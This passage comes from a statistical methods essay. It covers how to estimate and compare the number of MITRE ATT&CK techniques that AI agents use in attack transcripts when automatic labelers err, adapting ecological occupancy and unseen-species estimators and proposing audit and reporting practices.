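If label counts vary around their averages as a Poisson distribution predicts, the odds that the agent used the technique are

[ψ/(1 − ψ)] × e^(−c) × [1 + c/(Nf)]^k.

Odds of 3 correspond to a probability of 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. The table gives the probabilities for a catalogue of 600 techniques, of which the agent used 60, with one false label per technique on average. The two right-hand columns are based on different assumptions about c.

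| Labels received | Probability of use if c is 5 | Probability of use if c is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 4% |
| 1 | 0.4% | 8% |
| 2 | 3% | 14% |
| 3 | 14% | 25% |
| 4 | 49% | 40% |
| 5 | 85% | 57% |
| 6 | 97% | 72% |

Adding the probabilities for all 600 techniques gives the expected total. Techniques without labels contribute too, so this total covers the whole catalogue and not just the list. A simulation gives the interval:

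1. Draw error rates from the range that the audit supports, and a plausible ψ and c.
2. Calculate the probability of use for each technique.
3. Count each technique as used or unused at random, according to its probability, and record the total.
4. Repeat several thousand times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

If c is 5 and the analyst knows all the inputs exactly, the expected total is about 60 and the interval is typically about 53 to 67. However, the total is sensitive to errors in the false positive rate. If the real rate were 30% higher than the analyst assumed, the expected total would rise to about 73.

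Look-alikes have about 18 false labels each, so they would all get a probability of use close to 100% unless the analyst gives them their own, higher false positive rates. Any technique the experts have confirmed should get a probability of 100%.

### Occupancy models from ecology

Ecologists have worked on a similar problem for two decades. They visit a set of sites several times, record whether they detect a species on each visit, and estimate its occupancy, the share of sites where it lives. The standard model allows for missed detections but assumes that nobody reports a species where it is absent. Royle and Link removed that assumption in *Generalized site occupancy models allowing for false positive and false negative errors* (2006).

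In their model, ψ is the share of occupied sites, p₁₁ is the chance of a detection on a visit to an occupied site, and p₁₀ is the chance of a false detection on a visit to an unoccupied one. The probability of a site's record, with y detections in T visits, is proportional to

ψ p₁₁^y (1 − p₁₁)^(T−y) + (1 − ψ) p₁₀^y (1 − p₁₀)^(T−y).

Software finds the values of ψ, p₁₁ and p₁₀ that make the records from all the sites most probable. In an ATT&CK version, techniques would replace sites and runs would replace visits. ψ would then be the share of the catalogue that the agent uses, and multiplying it by the catalogue's size would give technique coverage.

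Small false positive rates had large effects in Royle and Link's data, which came from 50 roadside stops that observers visited 11 times. The song sparrow's estimated occupancy fell from 52% to 41% when the model allowed for false positives, at an estimated rate of only 1.9% per visit. For the common yellowthroat, with an estimated rate of 10%, occupancy fell from 72% to 36%. The true occupancy of these birds was unknown, but in simulations where the species occupied 60% of sites and the false positive rate was 5%, the standard model's estimates averaged 69% to 72%, while those from the model that allowed for false positives averaged 58% to 60%.

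The formula does not determine which group of sites is occupied. It fits the data equally well if 80% of sites are occupied, with detection rates of 70% at occupied sites and 40% at unoccupied ones, or if 20% are occupied and the two rates are swapped. Royle and Link resolve this by assuming that the detection rate is higher at occupied sites (p₁₁ > p₁₀). That assumption may fail for ATT&CK labels, because a look-alike can be falsely labeled in more runs than a rarely used technique is correctly labeled.

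Another problem is that the model uses one detection rate for all occupied sites, although techniques differ in how often an agent uses them. An agent may execute commands in every run but exploit a particular service in only one, and the model could then misclassify the rarely used technique as a false positive. *Improving occupancy estimation when two types of observational error occur* (Miller, Nichols and colleagues, 2011) reports that ecologists often got unrealistic estimates for this reason.

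Their solution is to include some certain detections, such as a frog that someone has caught and identified. In an experiment with recorded frog calls at sites of known status, the standard model overestimated occupancy by nearly 80%. When Miller and colleagues marked a small share of the correct detections as certain, their models were highly accurate. Expert-confirmed labels could serve the same purpose in an ATT&CK study.

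In *A comparison of statistical methods for deriving occupancy estimates* (2025), Katsis, Rhinehart and colleagues tested these models with an automatic classifier. They recorded audio at 58 sites in Belize and had a neural network score each four-second clip for howler monkeys. People checked the recordings extensively and found monkeys at 32 sites, or 55%. The table compares that figure with the estimates from several methods.

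| Method | Human checks | Estimated share of sites |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | Ten high-scoring clips per site | 57% |
| Standard model | Ten random clips per site | 26% |
| Royle–Link model | None | 56% |
| Miller model with certain and uncertain detections | Ten high-scoring clips per site | 68% |
| Model of detection counts | None | 30% |
| Two models of the raw scores | None | 72% and 91% |

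The Royle–Link estimate was accurate here, but it was off by up to 45 percentage points when the researchers set a low score threshold for detections. With a very low threshold, the Miller model in the table gave 97% or 16%, depending on which clips people had checked. Katsis and colleagues conclude that false-positive models are less practical because users must choose such settings in advance. They recommend checking high-scoring clips and using the standard model, at least for a good classifier and an animal that is easy to hear. The reference figure of 55% came partly from the same clips, which may make the recommended method look somewhat better than it is.

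Checking the ten high-scoring clips confirmed monkeys at only 21 sites, or 36%. The standard model raised this to 57% by estimating how often the clips would miss monkeys that were present. An ATT&CK analyst could have experts confirm techniques run by run, then use the standard model to estimate how many the labeler missed. Techniques the agent uses very rarely would still be hard to estimate.

More complex models can also fail to produce a usable answer. In *Mislabeled and Misunderstood* (2026), a study of large mammals in India, the false-positive models did not converge properly. The researchers went back to the standard model and used only the certain detections.

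### Techniques the labeler missed

To find techniques that the agent used but the labeler never marked, the auditor can use the broad second labeler suggested for the audit. Experts then need to check only the techniques not yet on the confirmed list, again stopping at the first real use of each. Bat surveyors do something similar with two of the approved programs. If they can't confirm an Indiana bat in the recordings labeled as that species, they search all other recordings with calls in a suitable frequency range, including those the software could not identify.

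Comparing two labelers' results also gives a rough estimate of how many techniques both missed. Suppose experts confirm 80 techniques from labeler A's list and 60 from labeler B's, with 54 on both lists. B found 54 of A's 80 techniques, or 67.5%. If B found the same share of all the techniques the agent used, the total is 60/0.675, or about 89. The two labelers together found 86, so they missed about three.

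Ecologists call this method capture–recapture and use it to estimate animal populations from the share of marked animals they catch again. The method assumes that the two labelers miss techniques independently, but labelers often make the same mistakes, so the estimate of missed techniques will probably be too low.

### Techniques that more runs would reveal

An agent may also know techniques that it didn't use in any of the recorded runs. These do not belong in the coverage figure for those runs, but they matter to anyone who wants to know what the agent might do in further runs. Ecologists estimate the number of unseen species with the Chao1 estimator, which Anne Chao published in 1984:

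Chao1 = S + s₁²/(2s₂).

Here S is the number of techniques observed, s₁ the number observed exactly once (singletons), and s₂ the number observed exactly twice (doubletons). If many techniques were observed only once, others were probably missed by chance.

For an agent, "once" should mean "in one run", because repeated actions within a run are not independent observations. Ecologists usually use the name Chao2 for the version that counts samples instead of individuals. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) use the method to estimate how many useful pieces of a prompt they have not yet found. They acknowledge a similar problem, because their search methods produce the pieces in batches.

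Suppose experts confirm 60 techniques across 40 runs, with 12 in only one run and 9 in exactly two. The Chao1 estimate is 60 + 12²/(2 × 9) = 68, so further runs would eventually reveal at least 8 more techniques. *The Rest is Silence* (2025), which applies the estimator to music collections, emphasizes that the result is a minimum.

False labels can inflate this estimate by much more than the number of false techniques. If the labeler adds 40 techniques that the agent never used, each in a single run, S rises to 100 and s₁ to 52. Chao1 becomes 100 + 52²/18, or about 250. The 40 false techniques add about 182 to the estimate because the formula squares the number of singletons.

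In the scattered example, the list has 401 techniques when the false labels are left in. If we count labels instead of runs, about 199 of these techniques have one label and 99 have two. Chao1 is then 401 + 199²/198, or about 600, which is the size of the entire catalogue. This correctly estimates how many techniques the labeler might eventually mark, but that number has little to do with what the agent can do.

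Biologists met this problem when they began to count microbes by sequencing DNA. A reading error can turn a known sequence into one that looks new, and such errors usually appear only once. Chiu and Chao (2016), in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, therefore discard the observed number of singletons and estimate it from the sequences seen two, three and four times. Their formula simplifies to

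estimated singletons = 4s₂²/(3s₃) − s₂s₃/(2s₄).

The paper applies the formula to viral DNA from pig feces, which contained 8,833 apparent types. Of these, 8,025 appeared once, 605 twice, 129 three times and 41 four times. The formula gives 2,831 singletons instead of 8,025, which lowers the Chao1 estimate of the total number of types from 62,057 to 10,261. The true number was unknown, and two other methods gave 1,990 and 846,113 for the same data.

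In the 40-run example, suppose six techniques appeared in three runs and five appeared in four runs. The formula gives 18 − 5.4 = 12.6 singletons, close to the 12 real ones. Replacing the 52 observed singletons with 12.6 lowers the Chao1 estimate from 250 to about 69. The correction works well here because every false technique appeared only once.

In the scattered example, the formula leaves Chao1 at 600. About 33 unused techniques have three labels and 8 have four, so the formula gives 199 singletons, the same as observed. A sequencing error nearly always creates a new sequence, but an ATT&CK labeler has to choose from a fixed catalogue. In a long transcript, its false labels fall on the same techniques two, three or four times, and the formula treats these repeated labels as real.

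The correction is also unstable when the counts are small. If one technique instead of five had appeared in four runs, the estimated number of singletons would be 18 − 27 = −9. *A shortcut to sample coverage standardization in metabarcoding data* reports that the original method could give negative results for sparse insect data and had to be adapted. Data from an agent with a few dozen techniques will often be at least as sparse.

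It is better to remove the false labels before applying Chao1 to the confirmed techniques. For each technique that appears in only a few runs, the experts need to check every run separately instead of stopping at the first confirmed use. Otherwise, they could count a technique with labels in two runs as a doubleton when the labels in one run are false and it is actually a singleton.

The labeling software can also distort the estimate by removing rare labels. *Key features and guidelines for the application of microbial alpha diversity metrics* notes that one common program for cleaning DNA data removes singletons while another keeps them. If an ATT&CK pipeline dropped every technique that appeared in only one run, s₁ would be zero and Chao1 would add nothing to the observed count, even if many techniques remained unseen.

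The number of singletons also helps in deciding whether to do more runs. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation will be a new technique is s₁/n, where n is the total number of observations. If the 60 confirmed techniques appeared 480 times in total, counting each once per run, the estimate is 12/480, or 2.5%. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025), which estimates how much language models know beyond what they have shown, warns that Good–Turing estimates can vary greatly from sample to sample.

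### Which methods have a track record

Ecologists have used all these methods on real data, but ATT&CK researchers have used them much less. One direct precedent is the supply-chain study described earlier, in which experts reviewed a technique list. Unseen-species estimators have also been used outside ecology. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied Chao1 to fuzzing, a method of testing software with large numbers of automatically generated inputs. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposed a way to test how reliable such estimators are in fuzzing, which was still an open question.

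| Method | Established use | Status for ATT&CK labels |
|---|---|---|
| Expert review of every listed item | Species lists from sound recordings | In use; stopping at the first confirmed action is a proposal |
| Presence test based on label counts | Bat surveys in the United States | Proposal, unsuitable for rarely used techniques |
| Occupancy models with false positives | Wildlife surveys, with mixed results for automatic classifiers | Proposal that needs confirmed labels and tests on known transcripts |
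| Chao1 | Ecology, and more recently software testing | Proposal, suitable only for confirmed techniques |
| Chiu and Chao's singleton correction | DNA sequencing | Proposal, doubtful because false labels can repeat |

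## Comparing agents and reporting a coverage claim

Comparing agents by their raw technique counts can mislead even when the same labeler labels both transcripts. In the scattered example, two agents each use 60 techniques, but the one that takes 10,000 actions appears to use about 401 and the one that takes 1,000 appears to use about 111.

Technique frequencies are less fragile. If the labeler has the same error rates for both agents, the difference between their observed frequencies is

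q_A − q_B = (r − f)(π_A − π_B).

The false labels cancel, and the difference shrinks by the factor r − f. They don't cancel in a coverage count.

### Equal amounts of data

The simplest remedy is to compare equal numbers of actions. If the analyst cuts the first agent's data to 1,000 actions, both agents appear to use about 111 techniques. Picking whole runs at random is better than taking the first 1,000 actions, because the early part of an attack may be mostly reconnaissance.

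False techniques remain even when the agents have equal amounts of data, and they can hide a real difference in breadth. Suppose two agents each take 10,000 actions, but one uses 60 techniques and the other 30. With false techniques included, their lists have about 401 and 390 entries, so a twofold difference looks like a difference of 3%. The analyst should correct both lists before comparing them.

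A coverage curve compares corrected lists at equal amounts of data. It shows the average number of confirmed techniques in m randomly chosen runs. If technique t occurs in Rₜ of an agent's R runs, the height of the curve is

Σₜ [1 − C(R − Rₜ, m)/C(R, m)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b runs from a. The fraction is the chance that none of the m runs contains the technique. Ecologists call this calculation rarefaction.

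For example, the agent in the Chao1 example had 60 confirmed techniques in 40 runs. Twelve of them occurred in only one run, and each of those has a 25% chance of appearing in a random sample of 10 of the 40 runs. If the 28 most common techniques occurred in about 15 runs each, the curve gives about 42 techniques for 10 runs. An agent with 45 confirmed techniques in 10 runs would therefore have slightly broader coverage for the same number of runs, despite its lower total.

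The curve requires experts to check rare techniques run by run, as Chao1 does. The analyst also has to choose whether to compare agents over the same number of runs, so that each gets the same number of attempts, or over the same number of actions, so that variety is compared for the same amount of activity.

### A separate audit for each agent

If the labeler's error rates differ between two agents, the comparison can reverse. Suppose agent A uses a technique in 30% of its actions and agent B in 28%. The labeler's sensitivity is 0.70 for A, which writes its own scripts, and 0.80 for B. Its false positive rate is 1% for both. The observed frequencies are then 21.7% for A and 23.1% for B, so B appears to use the technique more. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, describes the same kind of reversal when a language model judges two versions of a product, and notes that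 more data only makes the biased estimate more precise.

Fiedler's biology questions show how large the error can be. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. Raw verdicts from the judge Mistral Large put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models with shared error rates put it 33 points behind. With separate error rates for each model, the Rogan–Gladen interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points.

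On the mathematics questions, the models were practically tied, but the correction using shared error rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. This happened even though the interval for the difference in judge quality included zero.

Coverage comparisons also need a separate search for missed techniques. Suppose the labeler misses 20 of one agent's techniques because that agent's scripts look unfamiliar, but only 2 of the other's. The comparison then understates the first agent's coverage by 18 techniques relative to the second's, even if experts have confirmed every technique the labeler found for both agents.

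If separate audits give independent estimates, the margin of error for the difference between them is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. For estimates of 83 techniques (75 to 92) and 70 techniques (62 to 79), the difference is 13, plus or minus about 12. That range excludes zero, which is evidence of a real difference even though the two intervals overlap.

### Changes in the labeler or the period

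A new labeler can change the count even when the agent hasn't changed. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared eight language models as judges of paired answers. Swapping the order of the answers changed 32% of the verdicts of the small model Qwen3-1.7B, but only 12% to 15% for several releases of the stronger MiniMax model. A study that switches labelers halfway should relabel all the old transcripts with the new one.

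When the labeler changes, the experts' labels from a random audit remain usable, because the analyst can run the new labeler on the same audited actions. A technique-by-technique review is harder to reuse, since the new labeler will mark actions that nobody has read and may report techniques that were not on the old list.

Labelers may also judge some agents differently from others. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites an analysis by the Arena team in which twelve models judged 1,460 pairs of chatbot answers. Most favored their own answers and those of closely related models. An ATT&CK labeler might similarly be too likely to accept a related agent's claim that a command worked, although this is conjecture. Auditing each agent's labels separately would reveal such a bias.

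Comparisons between periods have the same weakness. Guru and colleagues report that Account Discovery rose by 8.9% between the two halves of the Navigator's study year, while Develop Capabilities fell by 12%. If the 8.9% is a relative change in the number of labels, a rise in labeling sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.87 could produce it without a change in behavior. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to another trend, the growing share of higher-risk actors. Auditing a random sample of accounts from each half would help separate changes in labeling from changes in behavior.

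### How often uneven errors create false differences

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, measured how often judge errors produce a statistically significant difference between groups that are really the same. When the groups are the same, a test at the 5% level should report a difference about 5% of the time. The study introduces evalstats, a package that corrects common significance tests with a version of PPI++.

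| Data | Tests on raw judge scores | Corrected tests |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated judges with various biases | 15% to 17% | 4% to 5% |
| Real judges, a different one for each group | 57% to 97% | 4% to 6% |

The ranges cover nine significance tests. A bias that affects every group equally cancels out in a comparison, so the false findings come from biases that differ between groups. Using a different judge for each group is an extreme case, but it resembles comparing a new agent's technique frequencies with figures another team published using its own labeler.

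Raw scores from automatic judges led to false findings even when the judges agreed closely with people. In one set of simulations with yes-or-no judgments, the false-finding rate was about 37% at a Cohen's kappa of 0.81. In a demonstration with 860 student essays on four topics, the average score from six judge models had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with human raters. The raw scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but the human ratings of all the essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47), and neither did the corrected test (p = 0.31).

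Arawjo recommends at least 30 randomly chosen human labels per group. When groups share tasks, people should label the same tasks in every group. This advice suits comparisons of common techniques, not rare ones. The corrected tests also don't apply to coverage, which is the number of techniques used at least once, not an average over actions.

### Noise and the link between breadth and risk

Labeling errors can also hide a relationship between breadth and something else. In the Navigator data, the correlation between an account's number of techniques and its risk score is 0.27, which Guru and colleagues call weak. If the errors in the two measures are independent, the usual formula is

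observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of breadth × reliability of risk score).

Reliability is the share of a measure's variation that comes from real differences between accounts. Measurement error multiplies the correlation between two measures by the square root of the product of their reliabilities, and the squared correlation by the product itself. In Schultzberg's example, reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 reduce a true squared correlation of 0.6 to 0.24.

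| Reliability of breadth | Reliability of risk score | True correlation if 0.27 is observed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.54 |

Guru and colleagues give no reliability for either measure, so the true correlation between breadth and risk could be higher than 0.27. Even a correlation of 0.54 would leave about 70% of the variation in risk scores unexplained.

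But the errors may not be independent. Claude grades part of the risk score and safety classifiers supply other parts. Both use the activity of the same accounts whose summaries produced the technique labels. An account with a long, detailed record could get both more technique labels and a higher score. That would inflate the observed correlation, and Schultzberg warns that correlated errors can have this effect.

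A second team could estimate the reliability of the technique counts by summarizing and mapping 100 randomly chosen accounts from scratch, then correlating its counts with the first team's. This comparison would miss mistakes common to both teams, so it would probably overestimate the reliability.

### What could lie behind the 482

No published evidence shows that the Navigator's figure of 482 is wrong, but the available totals allow a very wide range of values. If, for example, 95% of the 13,873 observations were correct, about 694 would be false and 13,179 correct.

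At one extreme, every false observation falls on an entry that another account really used, so all 482 entries are real and the errors affect only their frequencies.

At the other extreme, the false observations fall on as many unused entries as possible. If each entry is recorded at most once per account, no entry can have more than 574 observations, the number of accounts for the most common technique. The 13,179 correct observations then need at least 23 entries, which leaves up to 459 entries that nobody used.

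| Where the 694 false observations fall | Entries nobody used | Real entries |
|---|---|---|
| All on entries that other accounts used | 0 | 482 |
| Half on used entries, half on unused ones, three to each | about 116 | about 366 |
| On as many unused entries as possible | 459 | 23 |

The low extreme is unrealistic. Even if the false observations were spread evenly across all 815 entries in the Enterprise and Mobile catalogues, the list would imply about 34 real entries, each used by nearly half of the accounts on average. That is hard to reconcile with the data, where the fourth most common technique appears in 55% of accounts and many others are rare.

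The Mobile entries also suggest that the mapping's errors repeat on a smaller set of entries rather than being evenly scattered. In a footnote, Guru and colleagues state that Enterprise entries make up 99% of observations, which leaves roughly 140 for Mobile. If the errors were evenly scattered, about 106 of those 140 would be false. The totals don't show how small the set of affected entries is. The true number of techniques could also exceed 482, because the mapping may have missed some entirely.

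The frequencies of the most common techniques are much more reliable than those of rare ones. If 5% of the 574 Develop Capabilities labels were false, the technique's share would fall from 69% to 66%. A technique with only a handful of labeled accounts could lose most or all of its labels.

Three kinds of data would narrow the range:

- **Accounts per entry.** If only 20 entries had one or two accounts, isolated errors could explain little of the total. If 200 did, experts would need to read at most 400 observations to settle them.
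- **An audit.** Experts would compare a sample of labels with the original account activity, since checking them against the summaries would miss any mistakes in the summaries.
- **The rule for "no technique".** Guru and colleagues write that all 13,873 observations mapped to ATT&CK categories. Perhaps they recorded only behavior that fit an entry. But if the mapping had to choose an entry for every behavior, some choices were probably forced.

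The written report charts observation counts for the 25 most common techniques, which are the least doubtful. Anthropic describes the interactive Navigator as a visualization of the techniques attackers used, and according to the report, it adds risk scores. Neither description mentions account counts for each technique, so it is unclear whether the Navigator supplies the numbers needed for rare techniques.

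### A reporting template

The template below uses the invented list of 120 techniques from the previous section, with further invented details.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Number of techniques and sub-techniques used at least once |
| Definition of use | Tool output shows that the action had its intended effect |
| Unit and amount of data | 10,000 actions in 40 runs of one agent |
| Catalogue | ATT&CK Enterprise version 20, with 706 entries |
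| Labeler | Exact model version, prompt and settings; "no technique" allowed |
| Raw count | 120 |
| Confirmed count | 71 |
| Corrected estimate | 83 (95% interval 75 to 92), or 12% of the catalogue |
| Audit design | Two experts checked all 70 techniques with five or more labels and a random 20 of the other 50 |
| Error rates | Sensitivity 85% on 100 planted uses (95% interval 76% to 91%); 10 false labels in 1,000 random actions |
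| Missed techniques | No search, so the estimate covers only listed techniques |

The report should also state which sources of uncertainty the interval includes. Here it reflects only the choice of which 20 techniques to check, and doesn't account for expert mistakes or for how the agent might behave in new runs. Fiedler recommends stating this for any corrected estimate, and making a weaker claim when the audit suggests that the error rates are unreliable. A comparison needs one column per agent and a separate audit for each.

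A supplementary file should give each technique's label count, the number of runs in which it appeared, the experts' verdict and a pointer to the best evidence. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)* is a useful model. It is a machine-readable list of the techniques in the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. The file names the ATT&CK version, and its entry for Account Discovery describes what the attacker did and cites a source, so readers can check it.

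### Questions about a headline number

A reader who sees only "the agent used 150 ATT&CK techniques" can ask:

- Does 150 include sub-techniques, and which version of the catalogue does it use?
- Does it describe one agent or many, and over how many runs and actions?
- Do plans and failed attempts count?
- How many of the techniques have only one or two labels, and has an expert read them?
- Could the labeler answer "no technique"?
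- If the number is higher than another agent's, did both have the same amount of data, the same labeler and their own audits?

Without answers, the safest reading is that a labeler assigned 150 different technique numbers at least once.

### What a correct count leaves out

Even a perfect count of techniques doesn't show whether an attack succeeded. One agent may carry out 40 techniques correctly and never reach its target data, while another may reach it with only five.

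Breadth is also a poor measure of skill, because simple and difficult techniques count equally. In the Navigator data, the kind of technique was more informative than the number. The 54 accounts that used lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, since Guru and colleagues describe lateral movement as among the activities weighted most heavily for risk.

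A count also doesn't show whether an agent can chain steps together. An agent that performs 20 techniques in 20 separate exercises gets the same count as one that combines them in a single intrusion, choosing each step based on the results of the last. Guru and colleagues attribute the espionage group's maximum risk score largely to this kind of orchestration, which has no ATT&CK technique number. A test such as AISI's 32-step simulated attack measures chaining more directly, because later steps depend on earlier ones.
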